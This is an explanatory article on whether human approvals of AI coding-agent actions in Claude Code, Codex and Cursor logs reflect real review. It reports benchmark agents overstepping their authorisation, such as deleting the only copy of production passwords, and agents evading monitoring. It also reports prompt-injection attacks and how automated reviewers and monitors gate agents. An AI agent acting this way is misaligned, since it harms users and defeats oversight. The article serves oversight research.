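# Telemetry signatures of rubber-stamp approval in AI agent deployments

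## What agent approval logs record

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools for actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. It can use the result of each action to go on to the next step without a person typing each instruction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software, and both companies publish descriptions of what their products log.

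Some of an agent's actions are hard to undo, such as deleting the wrong folder, sending a password to a stranger or overwriting a colleague's work. The software therefore often pauses and shows the user an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. The answer goes into a log, and many organisations collect these logs centrally as telemetry. Ten thousand logged approvals may come from people who weighed each request or from rubber-stamp approval, meaning approval given without an assessment that could have led to rejection.

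### The routes an action can take

Most agent actions never go to a person for approval. In Claude Code, Anthropic keeps a fixed list of read-only tools, such as file reads and text search, that run immediately. Users can also add allow-rules, which approve in advance every action that matches a pattern. Deny-rules block matching actions in every mode, and according to Anthropic, Claude Code checks them before allow-rules.

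An action that no list or rule has settled goes to a reviewer. In Manual mode the reviewer is the user, who gets a prompt that, according to Anthropic, shows what the agent is about to do and then the options. In auto mode a model allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Anthropic designed this model to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users can also skip review by choosing `bypassPermissions` mode, which approves every action that reaches the mode check, except a few that Anthropic lets no mode approve automatically.

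Codex sorts actions mainly by where they take effect. It runs inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, where it may read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands freely. Any action that reaches outside the sandbox needs approval, and a setting in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* sends requests to either the user or an automated reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

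Those seven denials leave 99.0% of the reviewed actions approved, or 99.93% of all actions. The approval rate that matters for human review is the share of approval prompts that a person accepts, which neither figure measures. To calculate it, an analyst has to filter the log to the prompts that people answered, and the log's fields make this difficult.

### One shell command in the log

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes `git push --force origin main`. The command would replace the team's shared copy of the project with the agent's version, which can wipe out other people's changes. The developer works in Manual mode and no rule covers the command, so a prompt appears. After 2.3 seconds, the developer picks "Yes".

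Claude Code can export approval decisions through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry data. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, an answer to an approval request produces a `tool_decision` event, which contains a timestamp, the name of the tool (such as Bash, which runs shell commands), an identifier for the call, a `decision` of `accept` or `reject`, and the `source` of that decision. If the organisation has also turned on tracing, which records each step as a timed "span", a `blocked_on_user` span records the wait in milliseconds, along with the same decision and source. After the command runs, a `tool_result` event records whether it succeeded and how long it took.

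The command itself is missing because Anthropic exports the text of commands only if the organisation opts in. Recent versions do record the program's name in the trace if it is on a fixed list, so an analyst would find `git` and the category `vcs` (version control), the same entry that a routine push to the developer's own branch would leave.

The waiting time may be missing too, because it is recorded through tracing, which is off by default and has to be turned on separately. An organisation that exports only events will have people's answers but not how long they took to give them. Anthropic still labels tracing a beta feature, and the names it uses may change between releases. Data can also go missing unnoticed, because by default the agent keeps running when an export fails, and the data is lost without a warning.

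The `source` field does most to separate people from settings. In an ordinary terminal session its six values mean the following.

| Value of `source` | What happened | Did a person respond to a prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | The user chose "Yes", or allowed file edits or reads for the rest of the session | Yes |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes" and "don't ask again", which saves an allow-rule | Yes |
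| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | Yes |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt; the log counts this as a rejection | Yes, without answering it |
| `hook` | A hook, an add-on check that runs before the action, returned the decision | Not necessarily |
| `config` | A rule, a mode or the built-in safe list settled it, or the prompt itself failed | No |

The value `config` covers many different cases. If the developer had picked "don't ask again", later pushes that matched the new rule would appear as `config`, as harmless file reads do, and Anthropic notes that the event does not record which setting applied. A rising share of `config` could therefore mean that users are writing more allow-rules or that the agent is reading more files. A separate event, `permission_mode_changed`, helps somewhat because it logs each mode change and usually what triggered it.

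Labels work differently in sessions that run without a terminal user or through the software kit for building Claude Code into other programs. In these sessions, later actions that match a saved rule are also labelled `user_permanent`, so one click can appear in the log as hundreds of human approvals. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged a prompt that failed for technical reasons as `user_reject`. It now logs the same failure as `config`, so a team that updated might see fewer rejections even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

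Rejections are also easy to misread in two ways. The `tool_result` event is recorded only for actions that ran, so an archive that kept results but discarded decisions would show 100% approval regardless of what reviewers decided. Some denials also involve no person. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise prompt for approval, and lets the agent continue.

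### Codex, and how automated reviewers appear

Codex has a similar event, `codex.tool_decision`. According to OpenAI, it records whether the action was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Export is off by default. OpenAI's list of representative events includes durations for model requests and tool runs, but not for the wait on a decision. This makes approval latency, the time between a prompt appearing and the person answering it, harder to get from Codex than from Claude Code.

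That description, from May 2026, is incomplete. A 19 March 2026 change to *codex-otel*, the part of OpenAI's Codex code that exports telemetry, added the label `automated_reviewer` for approvals by the automated reviewer, alongside `user` and `config`. The stated purpose was to log these approvals "distinctly", which suggests that earlier versions recorded them under one of the other two labels. Anyone comparing Codex logs from before and after that date would need to know which one.

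According to Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, a desktop agent for general work, a decision by the automated reviewer still carries the source `config` but has an extra field, `classifier_verdict`. The field has four possible values: `allow`, `block`, `no_verdict` and `unavailable`. The last two also result in denial, so a denied action may only mean that the check broke down. As of late November 2026, the Cowork page refers readers to the Claude Code documentation for the full meaning of the field, so Claude Code presumably uses it too. The Claude Code documentation of 10 October did not list the field, so approvals by a model and by a stored rule probably look identical in logs from that period.

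### What is missing, and what an analyst can still compute

Neither company documents a field that records whether the person read the request. Someone who approves after 2.3 seconds may be an expert who recognised the command at a glance or a person approving by reflex.

The log also records no measure of risk for a person's decision. Even the full text of the command would not be enough to judge the risk, because a forced push to a practice project harms nobody. Nor does the log show what the developer already knew. The developer may have asked for exactly this push a minute earlier and had no need to study the prompt. The earlier instruction might reveal that, but both products omit its text unless the organisation asks for it. Automated reviewers are given more context than the log contains. OpenAI gives its reviewer a compact transcript of the session and the exact request, and the reviewer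 returns a rationale when it rejects an action, whereas a person's "Yes" is recorded without a reason.

The largest gap in these logs is that they don't record whether an action caused harm. In a `tool_result` event, success means only that the command finished without an error, so a forced push that destroys a week of a colleague's work is still logged as a success.

With the right settings, an analyst can derive four signals from such logs. The first two are the approval rate, which is how often people accept what the agent proposes, and approval latency, which is how long they take. The third is whether rejections rise with risk, which the analyst can check only if the logs include the command text and someone grades the actions by danger. The fourth is the spread of auto-approve, meaning any setting that lets actions run without a person answering a prompt for each one. It shows how much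 of the agent's work no longer gets human review.

### Dangerous requests, harmless requests

Judging a reviewer requires knowing, for each request, whether the action was dangerous and whether the reviewer approved it. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous request** | A: caught | B: missed |
| **Harmless request** | C: rejected needlessly | D: rightly approved |

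The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer rejects, A / (A + B). The false rejection rate is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer rejects, C / (C + D). The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous, (A + B) / (A + B + C + D).

A log records only the column totals, A + C and B + D. Two deployments could therefore each log ten rejections in 1,000 requests, an approval rate of 99%, but have very different catch rates. If the agent in the first made ten dangerous requests and the reviewer rejected them all, the catch rate was 100%. If the reviewer in the second approved all ten dangerous requests and rejected ten harmless ones, perhaps over style, the catch rate was zero.

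Measuring how often a reviewer catches dangerous requests requires knowing which requests were dangerous. When Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's automated reviewer, it approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of real internal traffic, but that traffic held too few dangerous cases to measure a catch rate, so they used synthetic ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped its task, for instance by weakening security settings, and 99.3% of those in which an attacker planted text to make the agent run malicious code or leak data. When the team widened the attack set to include deletions and tampering, the denial rate fell to 90.2%, mainly because the reviewer judged some cases not serious enough to block. The researchers often agreed, which shows that classifying a request as dangerous is itself a judgement.

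### Protection and consent ritual

Approval prompts provide protection if they reduce harm compared with the same deployment without them. They are a consent ritual if they produce a record of consent but leave the harm about the same. An approval log can't directly show which is true, because it covers only the deployment with prompts.

Even a complete version of the table above would not show how much harm the prompts prevent or cause. If the developer had refused the forced push but the team's server was already set to reject forced pushes, the table would count a catch even though the prompt had prevented nothing. Prompts can also cause harm that never shows up as an approved request. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who, frustrated by the interruptions, switch to a mode with no enforced limits, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with the word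 `python`. Any resulting harm is partly due to the prompts.

Careful review can also be ineffective. A reviewer who studies every request but cannot recognise a dangerous command is not rubber-stamping, but the harm may be the same as if no prompt had appeared.

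## Four readings of a log full of approvals

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the approval prompts they see. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, but they may also be giving each request about as much attention as it deserves, or checking the work at some other point. An ordinary log probably can't show which of these is true.

### The approvals are a ritual

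Anthropic published the 97% figure to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automated reviewer. Under manual review, developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex. It concedes that most prompts probably concern safe commands. But the same product's users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, so they are willing to say no to the agent.

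In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak make the same argument about Cursor, a rival coding tool. They say that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Both companies offer an automated reviewer as the solution, which gives them a reason to favour this explanation. Academic researchers have reached a similar conclusion. In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and concluded that relying heavily on prompts risks fatiguing people, so that they ignore warnings or grant too much access. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike.

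Fatigue is only part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, so even an alert, careful reviewer would learn little from the prompt.

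Amazon Web Services (AWS) draws a different practical lesson from Anthropic's and recommends sorting an agent's actions by risk. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none leaves the agent's autonomy unbounded. Under its scheme, read-only operations run without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter checks. AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, because showing only the proposed action turns review into "a formality". It recommends that fixed rules ultimately determine an action's risk level, because an attacker could get a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent to classify a dangerous request as harmless.

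AWS is similarly cautious about allow-rules. It accepts advance approval for a specific command or resource, but advises against wildcard grants, which remove human oversight by approving every future operation of a given type.

On the ritual reading, an approval can also shift blame onto the person who gave it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. Its example is a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot, and who is blamed for missing the error if the chatbot recommends the wrong medicine. Approval prompts can put a developer in the same position. Cursor makes users responsible for evaluating the suggestions they use, but *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) points out that Cursor also offers a product that evaluates code changes against criteria the user set once and records the result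 as an approval. On an ordinary reading of the contract, the user remains responsible even when the product does the evaluation.

AWS advises customers to log the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation and the decision, and says that such a record satisfies compliance requirements. A reviewer who never read the request would leave the same entries, so the log can be useful for compliance even when no real review took place. AWS also advises customers to search their review data for signs of fatigue, but it does not specify which patterns would count.

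### Quick approval is a sensible use of time

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, rejected the idea that people who ignore security warnings are lazy. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that security advice costs time for everyone who follows it, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If a fraction p of users suffer harm H each year, and the advice lowers that fraction by Δp, then following it is worthwhile only if

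cost per user < Δp × H.

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is then six minutes per user per year, so even advice that stopped every attack should take less than one second a day to follow. For phishing, Herley estimated that 0.37% of users became victims each year. If each lost ten hours, the average loss would be 2.22 minutes per user per year. A user who spent one minute a day studying web addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, or 164 times the average loss from phishing.

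The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts. A developer who receives 100 prompts a day and reads each for 10 seconds spends about 17 minutes a day reading, or about 64 hours over 230 working days. The organisation has to weigh those hours against the expected loss that the reading avoids.

If a typical accident takes 40 hours to repair, careful reading has to prevent 1.6 accidents a year, or one for every 14,400 prompts, to save as much time as it takes. If it stops half of the dangerous requests that would otherwise get through, at least one request in 7,200 has to be dangerous for reading to be worth the time. That rate could well be lower in a project where the agent mostly runs tests and edits files that are easy to restore, and quick approval would then be the better policy.

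The result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the accident were a leak that took up 4,000 hours, a developer would need to prevent only one in about 62 years. Herley complained that security experts describe the worst case rather than the average one that users experience, and that the two differ enormously when victims are rare. But a rare, very large loss still counts towards the average, and an organisation may have no good estimate of how often its agents would cause one.

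A sensible reviewer would spend more time on some prompts than others, rather than ten seconds on each. One who glanced at 95 prompts for a second each and studied the other five for a minute each would need less than seven minutes a day. People report doing something like this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These figures are self-reported, and the strategy works only if a glance is enough to pick out the five prompts that matter, which it may not be for a command like `python3 setup.py`.

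The person who approves an action may not bear the loss if it goes wrong. Herley noted that banks refunded most victims of online fraud, which left users with even less reason to make an effort. Similarly, a developer who approves a forced push without checking it saves ten seconds, while colleagues may lose a week of work. The quick approval can be reasonable for the developer but bad for the team. Herley avoided this problem by adding up effort and losses across all users, and an organisation would need to do the same.

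Herley thought much security advice was beneficial, leaving aside the effort it required, and did not conclude that people should ignore it. He wanted fewer demands, ranked by importance and aimed at the people most at risk. AWS recommends something close to this, so someone who thinks approvals are a ritual and someone who thinks they are reasonable could agree on the remedy while still disagreeing about whether today's users are missing anything that matters.

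### The supervision happens somewhere else

A person can supervise an agent closely without reading its approval prompts. Anthropic argued in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and does not require approving every action. Anthropic's experienced users auto-approved more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. The company also had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that other organisations built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that figure is roughly right, most mistakes leave some chance of repair.

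*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The researchers found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another read and approved every line of finished code. A log of approval prompts would capture little of this work, and a developer who has just spent half an hour correcting the agent's plan may have no reason to reject anything afterward.

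In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits beforehand. Some products now follow the same pattern. The coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a plan and later a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code), according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

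It is less clear how well this other supervision works. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched the agent in real time, and the researchers describe their oversight as "efficient, not perfect". Several relied on the plan to tell them what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In the survey, 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. Limits set in advance can also fall short. In an experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users had written themselves blocked less overreach than either action-by-action approval or an automated reviewer.

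Supervision elsewhere can replace the approval prompt only for harm that people can still undo when they find it. Someone who reviews the work at the end can restore a function the agent deleted, but can't take back a password it has already sent to a stranger.

### An ordinary log cannot settle it

All of these arguments depend on what happens when a request is dangerous, and ordinary logs contain few requests known to be dangerous. Gomes and McPeak had the same shortage as Trębacz and colleagues when they tested Cursor's automated reviewer. They reduced about 12 hours of internal sessions to 6,122 labelled actions, but still had to invent cases in which an agent read secrets or touched production data. The developer in the calculation above answers 23,000 prompts a year, of which only two or three would be dangerous if the rate were one in 10,000.

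Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, offer a useful way to state the problem. They studied people who wrote programs with a coding agent, and they distinguish three kinds of oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. The researchers measured it by asking participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness.
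- **Behavioral oversight** is what an observer can see people do to check the work, such as inspecting code, rereading the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether that checking found and fixed a defect that the researchers had planted.

Participants often felt confident about work in which they had missed a planted defect. Visible activity is also ambiguous, since someone who types nothing for a minute may be reading closely and someone who runs test after test may be testing the wrong thing. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore argue that leaving the final approval to the user does not by itself establish meaningful human responsibility.

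An approval log records only a small part of behavioral oversight. It cannot show that oversight of a harmless request was effective, because the request contained no problem for the reviewer to find.

Richer logs would help less than one might expect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a report, which is fine, and publish the report an hour later, which also looks fine to a reviewer who has forgotten what is in it. The paper also cites Wang's research on "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and the computer carries out another. The log could then contain a careful approval of an action that the computer never carried out.

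People who take this position want different evidence, either from planted requests (such as the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to 1,053 paid testers) or from records of harm. But they can be too sceptical of logs. Nobody reads forty long commands in twenty seconds, so a log can sometimes disprove a claim of careful review, even if it can never confirm one.

### Where the readings part

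Whether approvals are a ritual or a sensible way to save effort depends mostly on whether people slow down when a dangerous request appears, but also on how often such requests appear and how much damage each accident does. The claim that supervision has moved to plans, interruptions and later reviews also depends on whether these stop harm before it becomes permanent. The sceptical position depends on how many of the logged requests someone can independently identify as dangerous. Each reading leads to different expectations for the four signals.

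| Signal | Ritual | Sensible economy | Supervision elsewhere | Log cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval rate** | Near total, and higher as prompts pile up | Near total, because most requests are harmless | Near total, because people correct the agent at other points | Any rate is compatible with good or bad review |
| **Approval latency** | Short, even for unfamiliar or risky requests | Short for routine requests, longer for risky ones | Short at the prompt; people spend the time on plans and results | A short wait may mean expertise or reflex |
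| **Rejections as risk rises** | Little change | A clear increase | Perhaps little change at the prompt, with more interruptions and rejected plans | Informative only if someone knows which requests were dangerous |
| **Spread of auto-approve** | Follows the number of prompts, and includes broad rules that cover dangerous commands | Begins with routine, easily reversed actions | Grows together with interruptions and later review | Shows how much people no longer review, but not whether harm has increased |

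The approval rate is the least useful measure for telling these readings apart, because it would be nearly the same under three of them. Comparing rejection rates across risk levels better shows whether reviewers are approving out of habit or sensibly saving effort, provided that someone grades each request's risk without seeing the reviewer's decision.

Planted requests would sharpen that test. If reviewers approved obviously dangerous commands as readily as harmless ones, it would be hard to argue that they were saving their attention for what mattered. Supervision could still be happening elsewhere, because a later check might have stopped the harm. To test that claim, an organisation would have to track dangerous actions after approval and record which ones did damage.

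## Whether a near-total approval rate shows careless review

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts. By August the rate was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign of reflexive clicking. That rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking, because careful and careless reviewers approve almost the same share of requests when dangerous ones are rare.

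### What the published figures count

Neither announcement gives the number of prompts or users, the period, or the permission modes that the figure covers. The mode affects the mix of prompts that users answer. In `acceptEdits` mode, unlike in Manual mode, Claude Code edits files and runs commands such as `rm` inside the working folder without asking, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic also doesn't say whether it pooled all prompts or averaged across users. Suppose one user approves all of 5,000 prompts, while ten others each see 100 prompts and reject 20. Together they approve 96.7% of prompts, but the average user approves 82%.

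The rise from 93% to 97% is therefore hard to interpret. Rejections fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%, which could mean that users became less careful. But newer models may propose fewer things that users dislike, and users who moved to auto mode no longer answer most prompts. The change in how Claude Code logs failed prompts would also raise the approval rate if Anthropic had been counting those prompts as rejections.

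Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject, and concludes that people scrutinise plans more than commands. However, the plan prompt offers only one way to refuse, "No, keep planning", which users pick to tell Claude what to change. A developer who wants a different test library would normally choose the same option as one who has noticed that the plan deletes a customer database. A user can also reject a plan several times before accepting it. If users eventually approve every plan, a 39% rejection rate amounts to about two rounds of revision for every three plans.

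Developers correct coding agents about this often in general. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after roughly 46% of the agent's turns by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting a failure. The figure is approximate because these developers are early adopters and a language model did the labelling. It still suggests that a 39% rejection rate for plans could be ordinary revision, and revising plans doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous command.

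The same doubt applies to the 3%, because Anthropic does not report how many of those rejections were about danger rather than taste.

### How the approval rate hides the catch rate

The approval rate depends on the three quantities defined earlier: the base rate p, the false rejection rate f and the catch rate c. A share 1 − p of all requests is harmless, and the reviewer approves 1 − f of those. The remaining share p is dangerous, and the reviewer approves 1 − c of those. Adding the two kinds of approval gives

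approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c).

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous (p = 0.1%). Five reviewers with very different habits would then have the following approval rates.

| Reviewer | False rejection rate | Catch rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 90% | 97.91% |
| Mostly inattentive | 2% | 10% | 97.99% |
| Rejects 2% of requests at random | 2% | 2% | 98.00% |
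| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 99.90% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The careful reviewer catches nine times as many dangerous requests as the inattentive one, yet their approval rates differ by only 0.08 percentage points. When two reviewers have the same false rejection rate, their approval rates differ by p, the share of requests that are dangerous, times the difference in their catch rates, here 0.1% × 80%. The perfect reviewer never rejects a harmless request, so it has a higher approval rate than the inattentive one and looks more like a rubber stamp.

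More data would not solve this. The gap would disappear if the careful reviewer rejected 1.92% of harmless requests instead of 2%, and an analyst can't measure the false rejection rate that precisely from an ordinary log. Even an analyst who knew p and f exactly would need about 125,000 answered prompts before a difference of 0.08 percentage points exceeded twice the sampling error. A developer who answers 100 prompts each working day would take more than five years to produce that many.

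Automated reviewers can have both a near-total approval rate and a high catch rate, and fatigue cannot explain their approvals because they do not tire. Before launching auto mode, Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, and it allowed 99.6% of them. It also blocked 83% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues reported the same combination of near-total approval and a high catch rate for OpenAI's reviewer.

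There is one situation in which a high approval rate does prove that a reviewer is missing things. The rejection rate R is the sum of needless rejections, (1 − p)f, and catches, pc. Catches can't exceed the total, so

c ≤ R / p.

Whether Anthropic's 97% approval figure is alarming depends on how often Claude Code's users face a dangerous request. If 10% of requests were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only 3% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If fewer than 3% were dangerous, a reviewer with the same rejection rate could catch all of them or none.

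### How often agents make dangerous requests

The most detailed measurements come from test tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless assignments and recorded whether they did more than the user had authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents exceeded their authorisation at least once in 10.8% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the underlying model.

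The 10.8% figure is the share of runs that were overeager, and each run contains many actions. If each run held 50 requests and each overeager run contained one dangerous request, about 0.2% of requests would be dangerous. A 3% rejection rate would be damning if 10.8% of real approval prompts were dangerous, but it could be reasonable at this lower rate.

The scenarios are also unusually tempting. Qu and colleagues admitted a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent would set off more of its traps than a scripted cautious one, so every folder contained something to damage. Most real folders probably don't keep the only copy of a password file next to junk files. The wording of the task also mattered. In 76 paired scenarios, removing a paragraph that spelled out what the user had consented to raised Claude Code's rate from 0% to 17.1% with one model. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points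 across the larger and more varied set of scenarios. Real users seldom write such a paragraph, but they do give other hints about what they want.

Some of the recorded overreach was also mild or wrongly flagged. Reading a sensitive file without permission counts as overreach, even if nothing leaves the computer. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged were acceptable.

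A second benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 harmless tasks. Its software steered each agent towards the scenarios where that agent had overreached most often, which is a good way to find weaknesses but makes the percentage a poor estimate of how common overreach is.

The differences between products probably generalise better than the rates themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with approval prompts turned off. Two organisations with the same approval rate could therefore face very different numbers of dangerous requests.

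Real traffic gives a rough upper limit on the base rate of dangerous actions. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of the employees' actions, and the company counted all of those blocks as mistakes. If every blocked action had instead been dangerous, and the reviewer had missed 17% of all dangerous actions, as it did in the smaller test, the base rate would be 0.4% / 0.83, or about 0.5%. The same calculation for OpenAI's illustrative breakdown, in which the reviewer denied seven of 720 requests, gives about 1.2%. If both reviewers caught only half of the dangerous requests in real work, the limits would rise to 0.8% and 1.9%.

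These limits are rough, partly because they come from staff at AI companies, who may use agents differently from other people. Anthropic's sample may also include actions that would never have triggered an approval prompt, in which case the share among prompted actions would be higher. Neither test can count dangers that nobody recognised.

Other evidence also suggests that serious misbehaviour is uncommon. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. SWE-chat sessions average about 110 actions, so if each affected session contained one attempt, about one action in 6,000 would be a severe attempt to evade monitoring. That figure covers only one kind of danger, though. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions appear irreversible, but this isn't a base rate for dangerous actions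 either, since many irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are what the user asked for.

On this evidence, dangerous requests are probably rarer than the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject, so those rejections could include nearly all of the dangerous requests or almost none. Anthropic's experiment with planted requests, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, is better evidence of careless review.

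### When a reviewer never says no

A reviewer who has never rejected anything looks more suspicious than one who rejects 3%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding which security tasks AI may perform unsupervised. Ghanem argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

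Whether Ghanem's rule is fair depends on how many requests the operator has seen. If each request independently has a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of meeting none in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%, a perfect reviewer has a 61% chance of meeting no dangerous request in 500 prompts, about a week's work for the developer who answers 100 a day. That reviewer will most likely have rejected nothing, and Ghanem's rule would wrongly count them as careless. After 3,000 prompts the chance is only 5%, so a record with no rejections is good evidence that the reviewer is missing dangerous requests. If only one request in 10,000 were dangerous, it would take 30,000 prompts, or more than a year, for the chance to fall to 5%.

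A record with no rejections is weaker evidence that a reviewer isn't mediocre. Someone who catches half of the dangerous requests and never rejects a harmless one has a 22% chance of reaching 3,000 prompts without a rejection. An organisation can gather evidence faster by pooling its reviewers' records, since six people who answer 500 prompts each answer 3,000 in total. But if none of the six has rejected anything, the pooled record can't show which of them would have let a dangerous request through.

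Ghanem's rule works better where errors are common. If a machine makes a visible mistake in 5% of cases, the chance that 100 cases contain no visible mistakes is 0.6%, so an operator who overrode none of them almost certainly missed at least one. This calculation requires the rate of visible mistakes, and a measured error rate may also include mistakes that the operator could not have detected from the request. Ghanem also recommends inserting known faults to see whether operators catch them.

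Real reviewers also reject some harmless requests, so a record with no rejections becomes unusual after far fewer prompts. A developer who rejects 2% of harmless commands would reject about ten in 500 prompts, and the chance of rejecting none is about one in 24,000. A Claude Code user with no rejections in 500 prompts is therefore behaving differently from the average user. They may be clicking by reflex, or they may be content to let imperfect but harmless commands run and fix the result later. An organisation would have good reason to look more closely, but the record alone would not prove carelessness.

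### A court that approved 99.97% of requests

Americans have already had a long public argument about a similar approval rate, that of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The court decides, mostly in secret, whether the government may conduct surveillance to gather foreign intelligence, and its judges usually hear only the government's side. *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (Clarke, 2014) reports that federal agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and the judges denied eleven. Critics took this 99.97% approval rate as proof that the court was a rubber stamp.

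The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied that the statistic left out most of the court's work. In letters to the Senate, Walton (2013) explained that the government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer examines it, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that lists any weaknesses. The judge then signals a likely decision. The government can add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or drop the application. The official statistics counted only the final applications submitted after this process.

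When the court began keeping track, it found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters between July and September 2013. Lawfare reported that official figures for all of 2013 showed 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, no denials and 34 modifications (about 2%). The court's influence looked more than ten times as large when the count included changes made before the final application.

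In 2015, Congress changed the reporting rules through the USA FREEDOM Act, which requires the judiciary to publish yearly counts of orders granted, modified and denied. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes this requirement in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. In its report for 2024, the office also counts an application as denied if the government dropped it after learning that the judge would not grant it. That year the court modified or partly denied about a quarter of the requests it decided.

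The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports both kinds of count for 2025. The court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, modifying eight of them. Of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or physical searches, it granted 157 (61%) as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

These changes show that the judges and their staff were reading the applications rather than rubber-stamping them, but not how much unjustified surveillance the court prevented. A modification might just shorten an order or add a reporting requirement, and Walton conceded that deciding which changes were substantial, and whether the court had caused them, could be "a judgment call". He also had an interest in defending the court.

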